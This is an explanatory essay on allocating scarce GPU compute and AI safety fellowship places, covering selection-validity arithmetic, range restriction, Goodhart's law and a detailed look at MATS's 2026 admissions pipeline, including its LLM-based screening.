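# How to allocate scarce compute and AI safety research places

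## What is scarce and what an allocation rule must decide

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Researchers in the field need compute, which is time on the expensive machines that train and run AI models, and supervised research places, in which an experienced researcher guides a newcomer's project for weeks or months. Few researchers can supply either for themselves, and demand for both exceeds supply, so computing centres, funders and fellowship programmes need an allocation rule, a procedure for deciding who gets what. They can have experts score the applications, draw names at random, serve whoever asked first, or charge a price.

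All of these rules rank applicants by some quantity, even if it is a random number. The more closely that quantity tracks the good an award would do, the more a rule gains over a random draw, but the resources needed to run the rule reduce that gain.

### Computing time and research places

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand* describes as specialised chips that process large amounts of data simultaneously. Providers measure their use in GPU-hours, counting each hour a GPU is occupied, whether or not the job does anything useful. Isambard's *Accounting*, a guide for users of the University of Bristol's public supercomputers, also counts in node-hours. Each Isambard-AI node has four GPUs, so one node-hour equals four GPU-hours. A job there must occupy at least one GPU.

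UKRI, the UK's public research funder, offers awards of up to 10,000 GPU-hours to first-time users and to people testing their code. Winners must use the hours within three months, and 10,000 hours spread evenly over that time would keep between four and five GPUs running day and night. That is still a large award for a typical academic. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% reported no budget for renting more from cloud companies.

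Compute is divisible. A provider who cannot spare 10,000 hours can offer 3,000, though the smaller award may be worth nothing to someone whose experiment needs one long training run. Compute is also perishable, because an idle GPU hour cannot be used later. Isambard's operators therefore cancel any hours left when a project ends. They also warn against saving hours up, because if many projects spend theirs just before the deadline, the queue grows so long that many jobs never start. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how British facilities share out computing time, reports that DiRAC, the UK computing service for theoretical physics and astronomy, cancels unused credits every quarter. Whoever allocates compute has to decide who gets it, how much they get and when they can use it.

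A research place cannot be divided, because someone either joins the programme and gets a mentor or does not. The main limit on places is mentors' time. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, even when there is money for more. This conclusion rests on interview impressions, and MATS gives no figure for the limit. But MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows for 100 mentors, which may indicate that the limit is low.

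A research place sometimes comes with compute, so one ranking of applicants decides who gets both. Each fellow in the autumn 2026 round of MATS, for example, receives $8,000 a month for compute and a stipend of $5,000 a month.

### Why requests outrun supply

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the country's shared research computers, received requests for 43,862 GPU units in its 2025 competition and awarded 13,673, or 31%. (A unit is a year's use of a standardised GPU, so faster and slower models count on one scale.) Research places are scarcer. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026, a selection rate (*p*) of 5.7%.

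Part of the gap exists because applicants don't pay for the time they request. The Alliance awards time based on reviewers' scores and other evidence about the project, and it estimates that providing one GPU unit for a year costs about $1,167. A researcher whose project would yield only $300 worth of science per unit still has good reason to apply, because someone else bears that cost. At the Alliance's rate, the 2025 requests came to roughly $51 million of machine time, and many applicants would surely have asked for less if they had to pay for it.

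A figure like 31% overstates unmet need. The Alliance reports that most applicants find their GPU needs hard to estimate and ask for more than they use. Some of this is caution, but some may be strategic, since an applicant who expects to receive a third of the request can ask for three times as much. Applicants can't inflate a request for a single fellowship place, but they can apply to several programmes, which raises the number of applications at each.

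*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 overview of hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many such programmes still take fewer people than they have room for. The second claim relies on research not yet published, so it needs some caution. If it holds, those programmes are short of applicants whom their selectors trust. Whether leaving places empty is a sensible precaution or a waste then depends on how well the selectors can judge applicants.

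Adding supply helps, but slowly. Canada's GPU capacity for the competition roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, but requests nearly doubled, so the share that the Alliance could meet rose only from 21% to 31%. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the British government has pledged more than £1 billion to expand its AI Research Resource, the group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI, to twenty times its earlier size by 2030. Many chip producers have already sold much of what they will make in 2027, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

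Even very rich organisations have to choose which projects get compute. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, then cut the compute of one of his teams in favour of another project. MATS, which offers AI safety research places, has moved to three cohorts a year, but the extra cohorts draw on the same few senior researchers, and new fellows will not be ready to mentor others for some time.

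### Applicant quality and added value

The allocator should try to increase the *value of the work*, which is what a place or a grant of compute adds compared with what the applicant would have done without it. This is a better goal than selecting good researchers. If *Y*(1) is the worth of someone's research with the award and *Y*(0) is its worth without, the value is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

Suppose two people apply for one place, and suppose we could score the research each will do over the next two years.

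| Applicant | Research without the place | Research with the place | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Ben | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Ada is a better researcher than Ben, with or without the place. If she gets it, they produce 90 + 30 = 120 points of research in total. If Ben gets it, they produce 80 + 60 = 140. A panel that picks the strongest applicant will choose Ada and lose 20 points of research. Ada may do nearly as well without the place because she has another offer, or already knows people who would advise her for free.

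Stronger applicants can also be the ones who gain more from a place. If Ben needed so much basic training that the place lifted him only from 30 to 35, choosing him would yield a total of 115, against 120 for choosing Ada. Whether stronger or weaker applicants gain more is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from outside research funding. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses two randomised trials with more than 53,000 community-college students in New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of 37%.

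The researchers then asked which students to remind if only half could get a reminder. Choosing the students least likely to file on their own, the obvious choice, did very badly. Choosing those most likely to file did fairly well. The best policy started with students in the middle, who needed only a reminder, and left the least likely for last. It kept about 75% of the benefit of reminding everybody, compared with 50% for reminding a random half.

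Need is sometimes a better guide, though. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that helping the people at highest risk of a bad outcome tends to beat a random draw. Helping those with the largest expected gain does better still if someone can estimate the gains accurately, which is hard. A text message is also a much smaller intervention than ten weeks with a mentor, which might do most for people who are further from succeeding alone. In research too, neither the strongest applicants nor the neediest are automatically the ones for whom an award makes the most difference.

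Nobody can observe both *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) for the same person, because a candidate like Ada either gets the place or doesn't. The Alliance can count papers written with its machines, and MATS can count alumni in AI safety jobs, but neither count shows what would have happened without the machines or the programme. When MATS asked former fellows in a 2025 survey what the programme had done for them, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional contacts. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply and the answers are their own opinions. And while greater skill adds to the research that gets done, a stronger résumé may only move a job from one capable person to another.

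### Proxies and the five families of rule

The allocator cannot observe the value of the work when deciding, so every rule ranks applicants by a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for value. The proxy's *validity*, written ρ, is its correlation with the value of the work across all applicants. A validity of 1 means the proxy tracks value perfectly, and 0 means it gives no help. Validity can also be negative. If Ada and Ben are the only applicants, for example, a perfect measure of ability ranks them in the wrong order.

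The rules fall into five families according to the proxy they use.

| Family | Ranks applicants on | Reason it might track value |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | Scores from reviewers, tests or interviews | Experts may recognise promising people and projects |
| Lottery | A random number | None: validity is zero by design |
| First-come | Time of arrival | Early applicants may be keener or better prepared |
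| Price | What the applicant will pay, in money or credits | People tend to pay more for what they expect to use well |
| Wage | The salary an employer pays or offers | Employers tend to pay more for people whose work they value |

Each reason in the last column is open to an obvious objection. Early applicants may just have heard sooner, and a high bid may reflect a laboratory's wealth. An employer's wage offer reflects what the work is worth to the employer, but AI safety research may mostly benefit other people. Merit is hard to judge, and MATS (2026), reviewing several years of its own admissions, called selection from applications "fundamentally noisy". It measured success by mentors' later ratings of the fellows, which are closer to ability than to added value, so even a much better forecast of those ratings would leave Ada ahead of Ben.

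Programmes can combine the families. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers draw at random among the applications that meet a quality bar, or among those whose scores they cannot tell apart. In a *scaled award*, a provider grants part of a request and sets the fraction by the score, the size of the request, or both. This suits compute better than mentoring, which is harder to divide. The Alliance uses scaled awards for requests for ordinary processors.

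### How to judge a rule

Five tests apply to all of these rules: the value of the work selected, the burden on applicants and reviewers, resistance to gaming, fairness, and speed.

The right comparison for the value of the work is a lottery over the same pool. Impressive winners prove little, because a programme that admits people like Ada will have distinguished alumni even if it doesn't change their careers.

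The time spent on applications and reviews is easier to add up, though the applicants' share is easy to forget. MATS says its first form for summer 2026 should take one to two hours. At that rate, the 2,203 applicants would have spent between 2,203 and 4,406 hours on it, or roughly 17 to 35 hours for every place offered. Those who advanced still faced some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. Operators of British facilities told Zachariadis and colleagues that an allocation review takes about 60 to 100 person-hours of reviewers' time. Once these hours are counted, a rule with a somewhat better proxy can be worse overall than one that takes less time.

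Gaming means changing the proxy without changing the value. Most computing centres charge users for the time they reserve, even if their jobs don't use it, and Zachariadis and colleagues argue that this rewards people for reserving too much. Credits that expire every quarter tempt users to run low-value jobs in the last week to avoid losing the balance. As more applicants learn to game a rule, its proxy becomes less valid, so a rule that worked well in its first year may not keep working.

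Fairness is the hardest of the five to define, because people mean different things by it. Operators and policymakers variously told Zachariadis and colleagues that a fair system rewards scientific merit, gives access in proportion to funding, treats everyone equally, or serves national priorities. These aims can conflict. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the time. Someone who wants equal access will object to that, but someone who cares only about merit may not if the strongest proposals came from those universities. Calling a rule fair is therefore not useful without specifying which of these senses is meant.

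Allocation decisions need to be fast because research questions become outdated, particularly questions about an AI model that a newer one will soon replace. Applications for MATS's summer 2026 round closed on January 18, and decisions were due between mid-March and early April, about two to three months later. The British computing services DiRAC and IRIS also run allocation cycles of several months, with a technical check and a committee decision before applicants are notified. ACCESS, a national computing programme in the United States, shortens the wait for newcomers by approving small requests quickly and reserving competitive review for large ones.

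## How much a weak ranking gains over chance

How much a ranking improves on a lottery depends on the ranking's validity, how much applicants differ in the value of their work, and how selective the programme is. Personnel psychologists worked out most of the arithmetic between the 1930s and the 1950s to find out whether aptitude tests with modest validity were useful to employers.

### The selection formula

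Suppose that a programme scores every applicant, and that we rescale the scores so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Let μ be the mean value of the work across all applicants and σ its standard deviation. Suppose also that scores and values are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud. An applicant with score *x* then has an expected value of

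μ + ρσ*x*.

At a validity of 0.3, for example, someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean should do work worth 0.3σ more than average.

The programme admits everyone above a cut-off *z*, which it sets so that a share *p* of applicants pass. To find the mean score of this group, write φ(*x*) for the height of the bell curve at *x*. The integral of *x*φ(*x*) over all scores above *z* is exactly φ(*z*), because the slope of the curve at *x* is −*x*φ(*x*). Dividing by the share admitted gives the *selection intensity*, which is how many standard deviations above the pool's mean score the admitted group stands:

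λ(*p*) = φ(*z*)/*p*.

The group's mean value is therefore μ + ρσλ(*p*). A lottery admits people whose scores average 0, so their mean value is μ. Ranking gains ρσλ(*p*) per place over a lottery.

With 126 places for 2,203 applicants, as in the MATS summer 2026 round, *p* is 5.7% and the cut-off is 1.58 standard deviations above the mean. The curve's height there is 0.115, so λ is 0.115/0.057, or about 2.0. A validity of 0.1 gains 0.2σ per place, 0.3 gains 0.6σ, and 0.5 gains 1.0σ. A computing centre that can grant 31% of its requests is less selective, so its λ is about 1.14 and a validity of 0.3 gains it 0.34σ. By the same arithmetic, ranking does worse than a lottery if validity is negative, as it was for Ada and Ben.

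Psychologists in the 1930s often judged a test of validity ρ by an index of "efficiency", 1 − √(1 − ρ²), which measures how far the test narrows the error in predicting one person's performance. By this index, a test with validity 0.5 is only 13% as good as perfect prediction, and one with validity 0.2 only 2%. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, argued that this was too pessimistic for an employer that can be selective. Suppose half of all applicants would do satisfactory work. If an employer uses a test with validity 0.5 and hires the top 30%, 74% of the new employees will be satisfactory. If it hires only the top 10%, 84% will be. They also found that a test with validity 0.5 helps an employer hiring 20% of applicants more than a perfect test helps one hiring 65%.

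Taylor and Russell's tables also show how much a weak ranking misses. If one applicant in ten would do outstanding work and a programme takes the top 5%, a ranking with a validity of 0.3 raises the outstanding share of those admitted from 10% to 25%. In a cohort of 126, that means about 31 outstanding fellows instead of 13, but about 95 places still go to people who would not do outstanding work. The programme would probably reject even the best of the 2,203 applicants, whose chance of getting in would be a little under 30%, about five times the lottery's 5.7%.

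Taylor and Russell counted all successes as equal. The formula above, which measures how much better each selected person is, comes from the psychologist Hubert Brogden. Roach's history of these methods for the US Air Force, *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection* (1984), credits Brogden with showing in 1946 that a test's validity equals the share of the largest possible gain that it achieves, so a ranking with a validity of 0.3 achieves 30% of the gain from perfect foresight.

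### When ranking costs more than it gains

Suppose that each application costs *c* to write and review. A programme attracts 1/*p* applicants for every place, so each place costs *c*/*p*, and the net gain from ranking is

ρσλ(*p*) − *c*/*p*.

Since λ(*p*) is φ(*z*)/*p*, both terms have *p* underneath and it cancels when we set them equal. Ranking beats a costless lottery only if

ρ > *c*/(σφ(*z*)).

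If *c* is 0.02σ, ranking uses up 0.35σ per place in the MATS example and is worthwhile only if its validity exceeds about 0.17. The table applies the same *c* to other selection rates.

| Share selected (*p*) | Selection intensity (λ) | Cost per place | Net gain at ρ = 0.3 | Break-even validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.04σ | 0.20σ | 0.05 |
| 31% | 1.14 | 0.06σ | 0.28σ | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.20σ | 0.33σ | 0.11 |
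| 5.7% | 2.01 | 0.35σ | 0.25σ | 0.17 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.67σ | 0.01σ | 0.29 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.00σ | −1.20σ | 0.75 |

When *p* falls from 10% to 1%, the selection intensity rises by about half, while the time spent on applications per place rises tenfold. The bell curve thins out so quickly that having ten times as many applicants makes the top ones only slightly better. At a validity of 0.3, the net gain peaks when the programme takes about 13% of applicants, so a programme with 126 places would do best with roughly 970 applicants. With 2,203 applicants, it could do better by drawing 970 names at random before anyone writes a full application, and ranking only those.

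The figure of 0.02σ for *c* is only an illustration. It fits an application that takes two hours to write and review, if one standard deviation of value is worth 100 hours of the same people's time. If σ is worth 400 hours, which is plausible for a place that lasts ten weeks or more, *c* falls to 0.005σ and the break-even validity to about 0.04. Interviews and work tests raise *c*, but a programme can limit the increase by giving them only to applicants who do well on a short first form.

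Expressing σ in hours or money has always been difficult. Brogden brought the cost of testing into the analysis in 1949, and the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser built it into the equations in their 1957 book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*. According to Roach, even they regarded estimating costs as the weak point of the method, and a reviewer in 1967 saw little sign that the book had changed how employers hired. The break-even condition is still useful without a precise σ, because a programme can work out how large σ would have to be for its process to be worth running, and then judge whether that value is plausible.

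### Existing selection and rejected applicants

The formula is easy to misuse. The psychologist John Hunter estimated that employers who hired through the public Employment Service could gain $79.36 billion a year by using a general aptitude test, and the US Department of Labor promoted the test with his estimate. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a chapter from a National Academies review of the test, found $1.5 billion to $10 billion more plausible, and the review committee was reluctant to publish even that. Some of the difference arose because Hunter assumed a validity of 0.5 and a standard deviation of productivity equal to 40% of wages, while the committee preferred 0.2 and 20%.

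The committee also objected to Hunter's baseline, which assumed that employers without the test were hiring at random, when many already had some way of choosing. If an employer already selects with a validity of 0.1 and adding a test raises it to 0.3, the formula should use the gain of 0.2. Similarly, if a fellowship's written form has a validity of 0.2 and adding an interview would raise the total to 0.3, the interview is worth 0.1 × 2.0σ, or 0.2σ per place, and it has to cost less than that. Validities don't simply add up, so two uncorrelated measures with validities of 0.1 and 0.3 combine to only a little over 0.3.

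Hunter's estimate also left out rejected applicants. Most of them find work elsewhere, so when one firm hires better people, other firms are left with worse ones. *Evaluation of Economic Claims* concludes that the formula may suit a single selective employer but can't apply to a whole economy, where nearly everyone works. AI safety research lies between these cases. Many rejected applicants will leave the field or never enter it, and then selection changes who does the research. But if two fellowships recruit from the same pool and one gets better at picking, part of its improvement comes from taking strong applicants who would otherwise have joined the other. The field then gains less than the better programme's results would suggest.

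### Range restriction

To use the formula, a programme needs to know the validity of its scores. Comparing the scores of the people it admitted with how well they did later gives an estimate that is too low, often by a lot, because the admitted people all had high scores and so there is little variation to correlate with later performance. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

The size of the effect follows from the same model. Let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among those admitted, with the whole pool's standard deviation set at 1. For a programme that admits everyone above *z*,

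*u*² = 1 + *z*λ − λ².

In the MATS example *u*² is about 0.14, so *u* is 0.38 and the scores of admitted fellows are less than half as spread out as those of applicants. The value of their work is nearly as spread out as before, since a score with a validity of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in value. The correlation within the admitted group is

ρ*u*/√(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²),

which comes to about 0.12 when the true validity is 0.3. A true validity of 0.5 would show up as about 0.21. With only 126 fellows, a correlation of 0.12 is hard to tell from zero, so a programme might well conclude that its scores are useless when in fact they are gaining it 0.6σ per place.

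When a programme ranks applicants on a sum of scores, each score can look almost useless among the people admitted. Suppose it adds a work-test score and a reference score, each with a validity of 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated across the pool. The sum has a validity of 0.42, but among the top 5.7% on the sum, each score correlates with value at only about 0.06. Anyone admitted with a mediocre reference must have had an excellent work test, and vice versa, so the two scores correlate at about −0.75 in the admitted group. A good reference therefore tends to come with a weaker work test, which offsets most of its advantage. If the programme dropped references because of the 0.06 correlation, the validity of its ranking would fall from 0.42 to 0.30, and it would lose about 0.25σ per place.

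A useful score can even look harmful. If the work test has a validity of 0.4 and the reference 0.2, the reference score will correlate with value at about −0.08 among those admitted. Checking the spread of scores doesn't reveal the problem either. When both validities are 0.3, the standard deviation of reference scores falls by only about a quarter. A programme that corrected for that alone would expect a reference with a validity of 0.3 to show a correlation of 0.23 among those admitted. To correct the figure properly, the programme would need to know everything that went into the decision, including the unrecorded impressions of whoever made it.

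### Validities in personnel selection

Personnel research has the largest body of evidence on how well employers can predict performance, and range restriction has caused problems there too. For about two decades, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary was the standard reference, and it put the validity of mental ability tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that such summaries had routinely overcorrected for range restriction. In about 80% of the underlying studies, researchers had tested people already in the job, whom the employer had usually hired on some other basis. Range restriction in those studies tends to be small, but the summaries applied a large correction derived from studies in which employers had hired people using the test itself.

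*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates, some of which are shown in the table. Validity should exceed the "low end" value in about nine out of ten settings. The last column gives the gain in job performance, in standard deviations, at a selection rate of 5.7%.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end | Gain over a lottery |
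|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.38 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.14 |

A structured interview, which asks every candidate the same planned questions, has much higher validity than an ordinary conversation. For mental ability tests, Sackett and colleagues also list a newer estimate of 0.23. Combining methods makes up for much of the reduction in the revised estimates. Across all possible combinations of one to five common methods, the average validity is 0.47, compared with 0.51 using older figures. Some personnel researchers dispute the revision, arguing that leaving out the correction understates how well mental ability tests work.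 They may be right for some jobs, but hardly anyone claims that a single method has a validity much above 0.5.

These figures are probably too generous for research places. Most of the studies predict how supervisors rate people's performance in ordinary jobs, while fellowship organizers want to know how much a place will add to someone's research. Suppose an interview has a validity of 0.42 for the quality of a fellow's research, and that quality correlates with added value at 0.5. If the interview predicts added value only by predicting quality, the two correlations multiply, and its validity for added value is 0.21. In the MATS example, an interview with that validity gains 0.42σ, or about 0.07σ after subtracting a cost of 0.35σ. If quality and added value don't correlate, selecting on even a perfect measure of quality gains nothing.

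Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and job knowledge tests suit people who already know the job, and many fellowship applicants are newcomers. Another reason for caution is that validity varies between settings, and an unstructured interview may have none in some of them. MATS has studied its own selection stages, and its results are a closer guide for AI safety than any average across ordinary jobs.

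### Heavy tails

A few projects may matter far more than the rest, so research value probably doesn't follow a bell curve. It may have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as they are for incomes. The formula still holds for any distribution of value, as long as the scores follow a bell curve and expected value rises in a straight line with the score.

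If expected value rises faster than that at high scores, the formula understates the gain. Suppose the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, and the best 5.7% of applicants would account for 28% of the pool's total value. If scores correlate at 0.3 with that logarithm, the top-ranked 126 will average about 1.76 times the pool's mean. If the best 5.7% would instead account for 47% of the total, the top-ranked 126 will average about 2.26 times the mean. A weak ranking is therefore worth more when applicants differ more in value, provided it still works at the very top. It may not if reviewers mark down unusual proposals and the most valuable projects tend to be unusual.

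Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a proxy as true value plus an independent error and work out the effect of selecting ever smaller shares from the top. If value and error are both normal, the correlation between proxy and value within the selected group shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. This is range restriction again and does no harm, because the group's mean value keeps rising. If value has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than the normal, mean value rises and then levels off as selection tightens.

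When the errors are modelled as a power law, extreme errors are even more common. As the cut-off rises, the mean value of those selected first rises, then falls back to what a lottery would give. Only applicants with an enormous error in their favour can pass a very high cut-off, and a poor applicant is nearly as likely to have one as a good applicant. When value also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If value has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising AI systems, describes as benign. If the errors have the heavier tail, the correlation between the proxy and value turns negative at the top.

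This is hard to turn into a limit on how selective a programme should be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a share smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive when errors have heavy tails. By that rule, even a proxy with a validity of 0.9 shouldn't be used to select less than about the top 49%. But they derive the rule for proxies with very small errors, and at a validity of 0.3 it gives an impossible share of more than 300%. In one of their own examples, where value and error both follow power laws, selection becomes harmful only when it picks about one candidate in four million.

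Their analysis does help with choosing a proxy. A reviewer who marks on a scale from 1 to 5 can be wrong by at most four points, so no applicant can win because of an enormous error. Citation counts, download figures and money bids have no ceiling, and one of them can be a hundred times too high. A programme that uses such a number can reduce this risk by capping it or taking its logarithm before adding it to other scores.

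### Goodhart's law and inflated scores

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but applicants who know what a programme rewards can also cause them on purpose. This problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

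*Embedded Agency* (2019), a theory paper on AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, drawn from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The regressional kind is the gap between a proxy and its target, which the formula already accounts for through ρ. The extremal kind appears when a relationship that holds for typical cases fails for extreme ones, as with power-law errors. In the causal kind, someone raises the proxy without affecting value, for instance by coaching applicants for a test. In the adversarial kind, people with their own aims exploit the proxy because they know someone else is selecting on it.

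If every applicant inflates their score by the same amount, the ranking and everyone's chances stay the same, and only the burden, *c*, changes. If all applicants spend longer polishing their forms and *c* rises from 0.02σ to 0.03σ, the break-even validity in the MATS example rises from 0.17 to 0.26.

Uneven score inflation changes who gets in. Suppose 2% of the 2,203 applicants, or 44 people, find a way to get a top score regardless of merit, and their work would be of average value. They take 44 of the 126 places. The programme fills the other 82 from the honest applicants, and at a validity of 0.3 its overall gain drops from 0.60σ to 0.42σ. If the work of those 44 people would instead be worth one standard deviation less than everyone else's, the gain falls below 0.1σ, far less than the 0.35σ per place that the ranking costs in this example. If there are 126 such people, they take every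 place and the programme does much worse than a lottery.

Inflators may well be worse than average, since people with weak applications have more to gain from inflating them. That would break the assumption that errors are independent of value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the mean value of the selected group falls without limit as the cut-off rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption more generally. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when value and error both have light tails, but they also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which too much selection does harm. A programme can protect the top of its ranking, even if a few people cheat, by limiting how far a determined applicant can push the score. A partial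 lottery among everyone above a quality bar gives more protection, because a perfect score then gives no better odds than any other score above the bar.

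## Ranking applicants for safety-research places

The most detailed public record of how a safety-research programme ranks its applicants is probably the one for MATS, whose summer 2026 round supplied the numbers for the earlier examples. It consists of 31 short analyses, dated May 10, 2026, which compare application data from several cohorts with what MATS mentors later thought of the fellows. The analyses are unsigned and sit on a separate website from MATS's own. MATS announced a cohort of the same size on its own site and described a similar order of stages to applicants. No official source confirms the correlations reported in the analyses, so they remain provisional.

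### The summer 2026 pipeline

MATS mentors work in *streams* of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. In earlier cohorts, the streams did most of the reviewing. In summer 2026, MATS scored all applicants centrally for the first time and passed only some of them on to the streams.

Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more of five tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, then screened out 212 of the 2,203 applicants for clearly falling below a minimum bar.

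An LLM also graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. On the empirical track, which 1,683 people had chosen, it produced a composite score:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Technical execution was itself a weighted sum of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%), so mathematics made up 7% of the composite. MATS multiplied the research-skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. An excellent researcher from a distant field therefore lost a fifth of the maximum composite, more than soft skills could contribute. This penalty for unfamiliarity may be sensible, but it counts against people who are changing fields, some of whom may have the most to gain from a place. According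 to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, the programme chose all these weights by judgement and did not fit them to data.

Applicants who got through then applied to particular streams. Mentors reviewed the applicants, often using work tests or interviews, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS reports how many applicants were left at each stage.

| Stage | Applicants left | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
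|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the LLM screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Engaged by a stream, for example with a work test | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by a stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The other 63 people whom streams ranked went on a waiting list. MATS's description of the process puts the number who advanced to the streams at about 600, not 804. The lower figure seems to refer to the empirical track alone, and MATS also advanced some people for reasons other than their composite.

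### How well the composite matches mentors' choices

The analyses mostly measure prediction with the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who succeeded had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is perfect prediction.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the whole empirical track. Much of that is circular, because MATS used the composite score to decide which applicants reached the streams, and the streams could not rank anyone else. Among the applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68, which is a fairer figure, though range restriction probably makes it somewhat too low.

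About 16% of applicants in the lowest fifth of composite scores still reached the streams, compared with nearly everyone in the top fifth, so the composite was not a strict cut-off. Mentors ranked 147 people on the empirical track, and about 22 of them had composites in the bottom three-fifths. If MATS had rejected everyone in that range, it would have lost them.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends a strict floor at about the 30th to 40th percentile of applicants who reach the streams, because it says those below it have almost no chance. Its figures contradict this. Streams ranked 19% of the bottom tenth, 7% of the next tenth, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth, compared with 38% of the top tenth. A floor at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the 130 people whom streams ranked in this sample. High scorers did do better overall,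 since streams ranked 29% of the top half and 17% of the bottom half.

More tests would not have brought the ranking much closer to the mentors' choices. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* adds other scores to the composite one at a time. Adding a coding test raised the AUC by 0.01. The largest gain was 0.05, and even that could be due to chance. It came from the part of a "research taste" test in which applicants judged a hypothetical research direction.

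This shows only that two steps of the selection process tend to agree. A polished CV may help applicants with both mentors and rubrics, even if it does not predict good research. Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when MATS ran the analyses, so evidence about performance has to come from earlier cohorts, which MATS selected differently.

### The coding test

Before summer 2026, MATS applicants took a standard programming assessment made by the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores from the last three cohorts before that summer with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

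| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs mean that admitted applicants scored about 0.75 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than rejected ones. The analysis gives anyone caught cheating a score of zero, which probably makes the test look a little better at predicting admission than it was. Among admitted fellows, however, test scores did not predict who would impress their mentors. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

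Range restriction is a less paradoxical explanation. Suppose MATS admits the one in eight applicants who make the best overall impression. Suppose also that this impression correlates at 0.5 with the coding test, which roughly fits the AUCs, and at 0.5 with the ratings mentors would give if they could rate every applicant. If the test correlated at 0.2 with those ratings across all applicants, the correlation among the fellows would be almost exactly zero.

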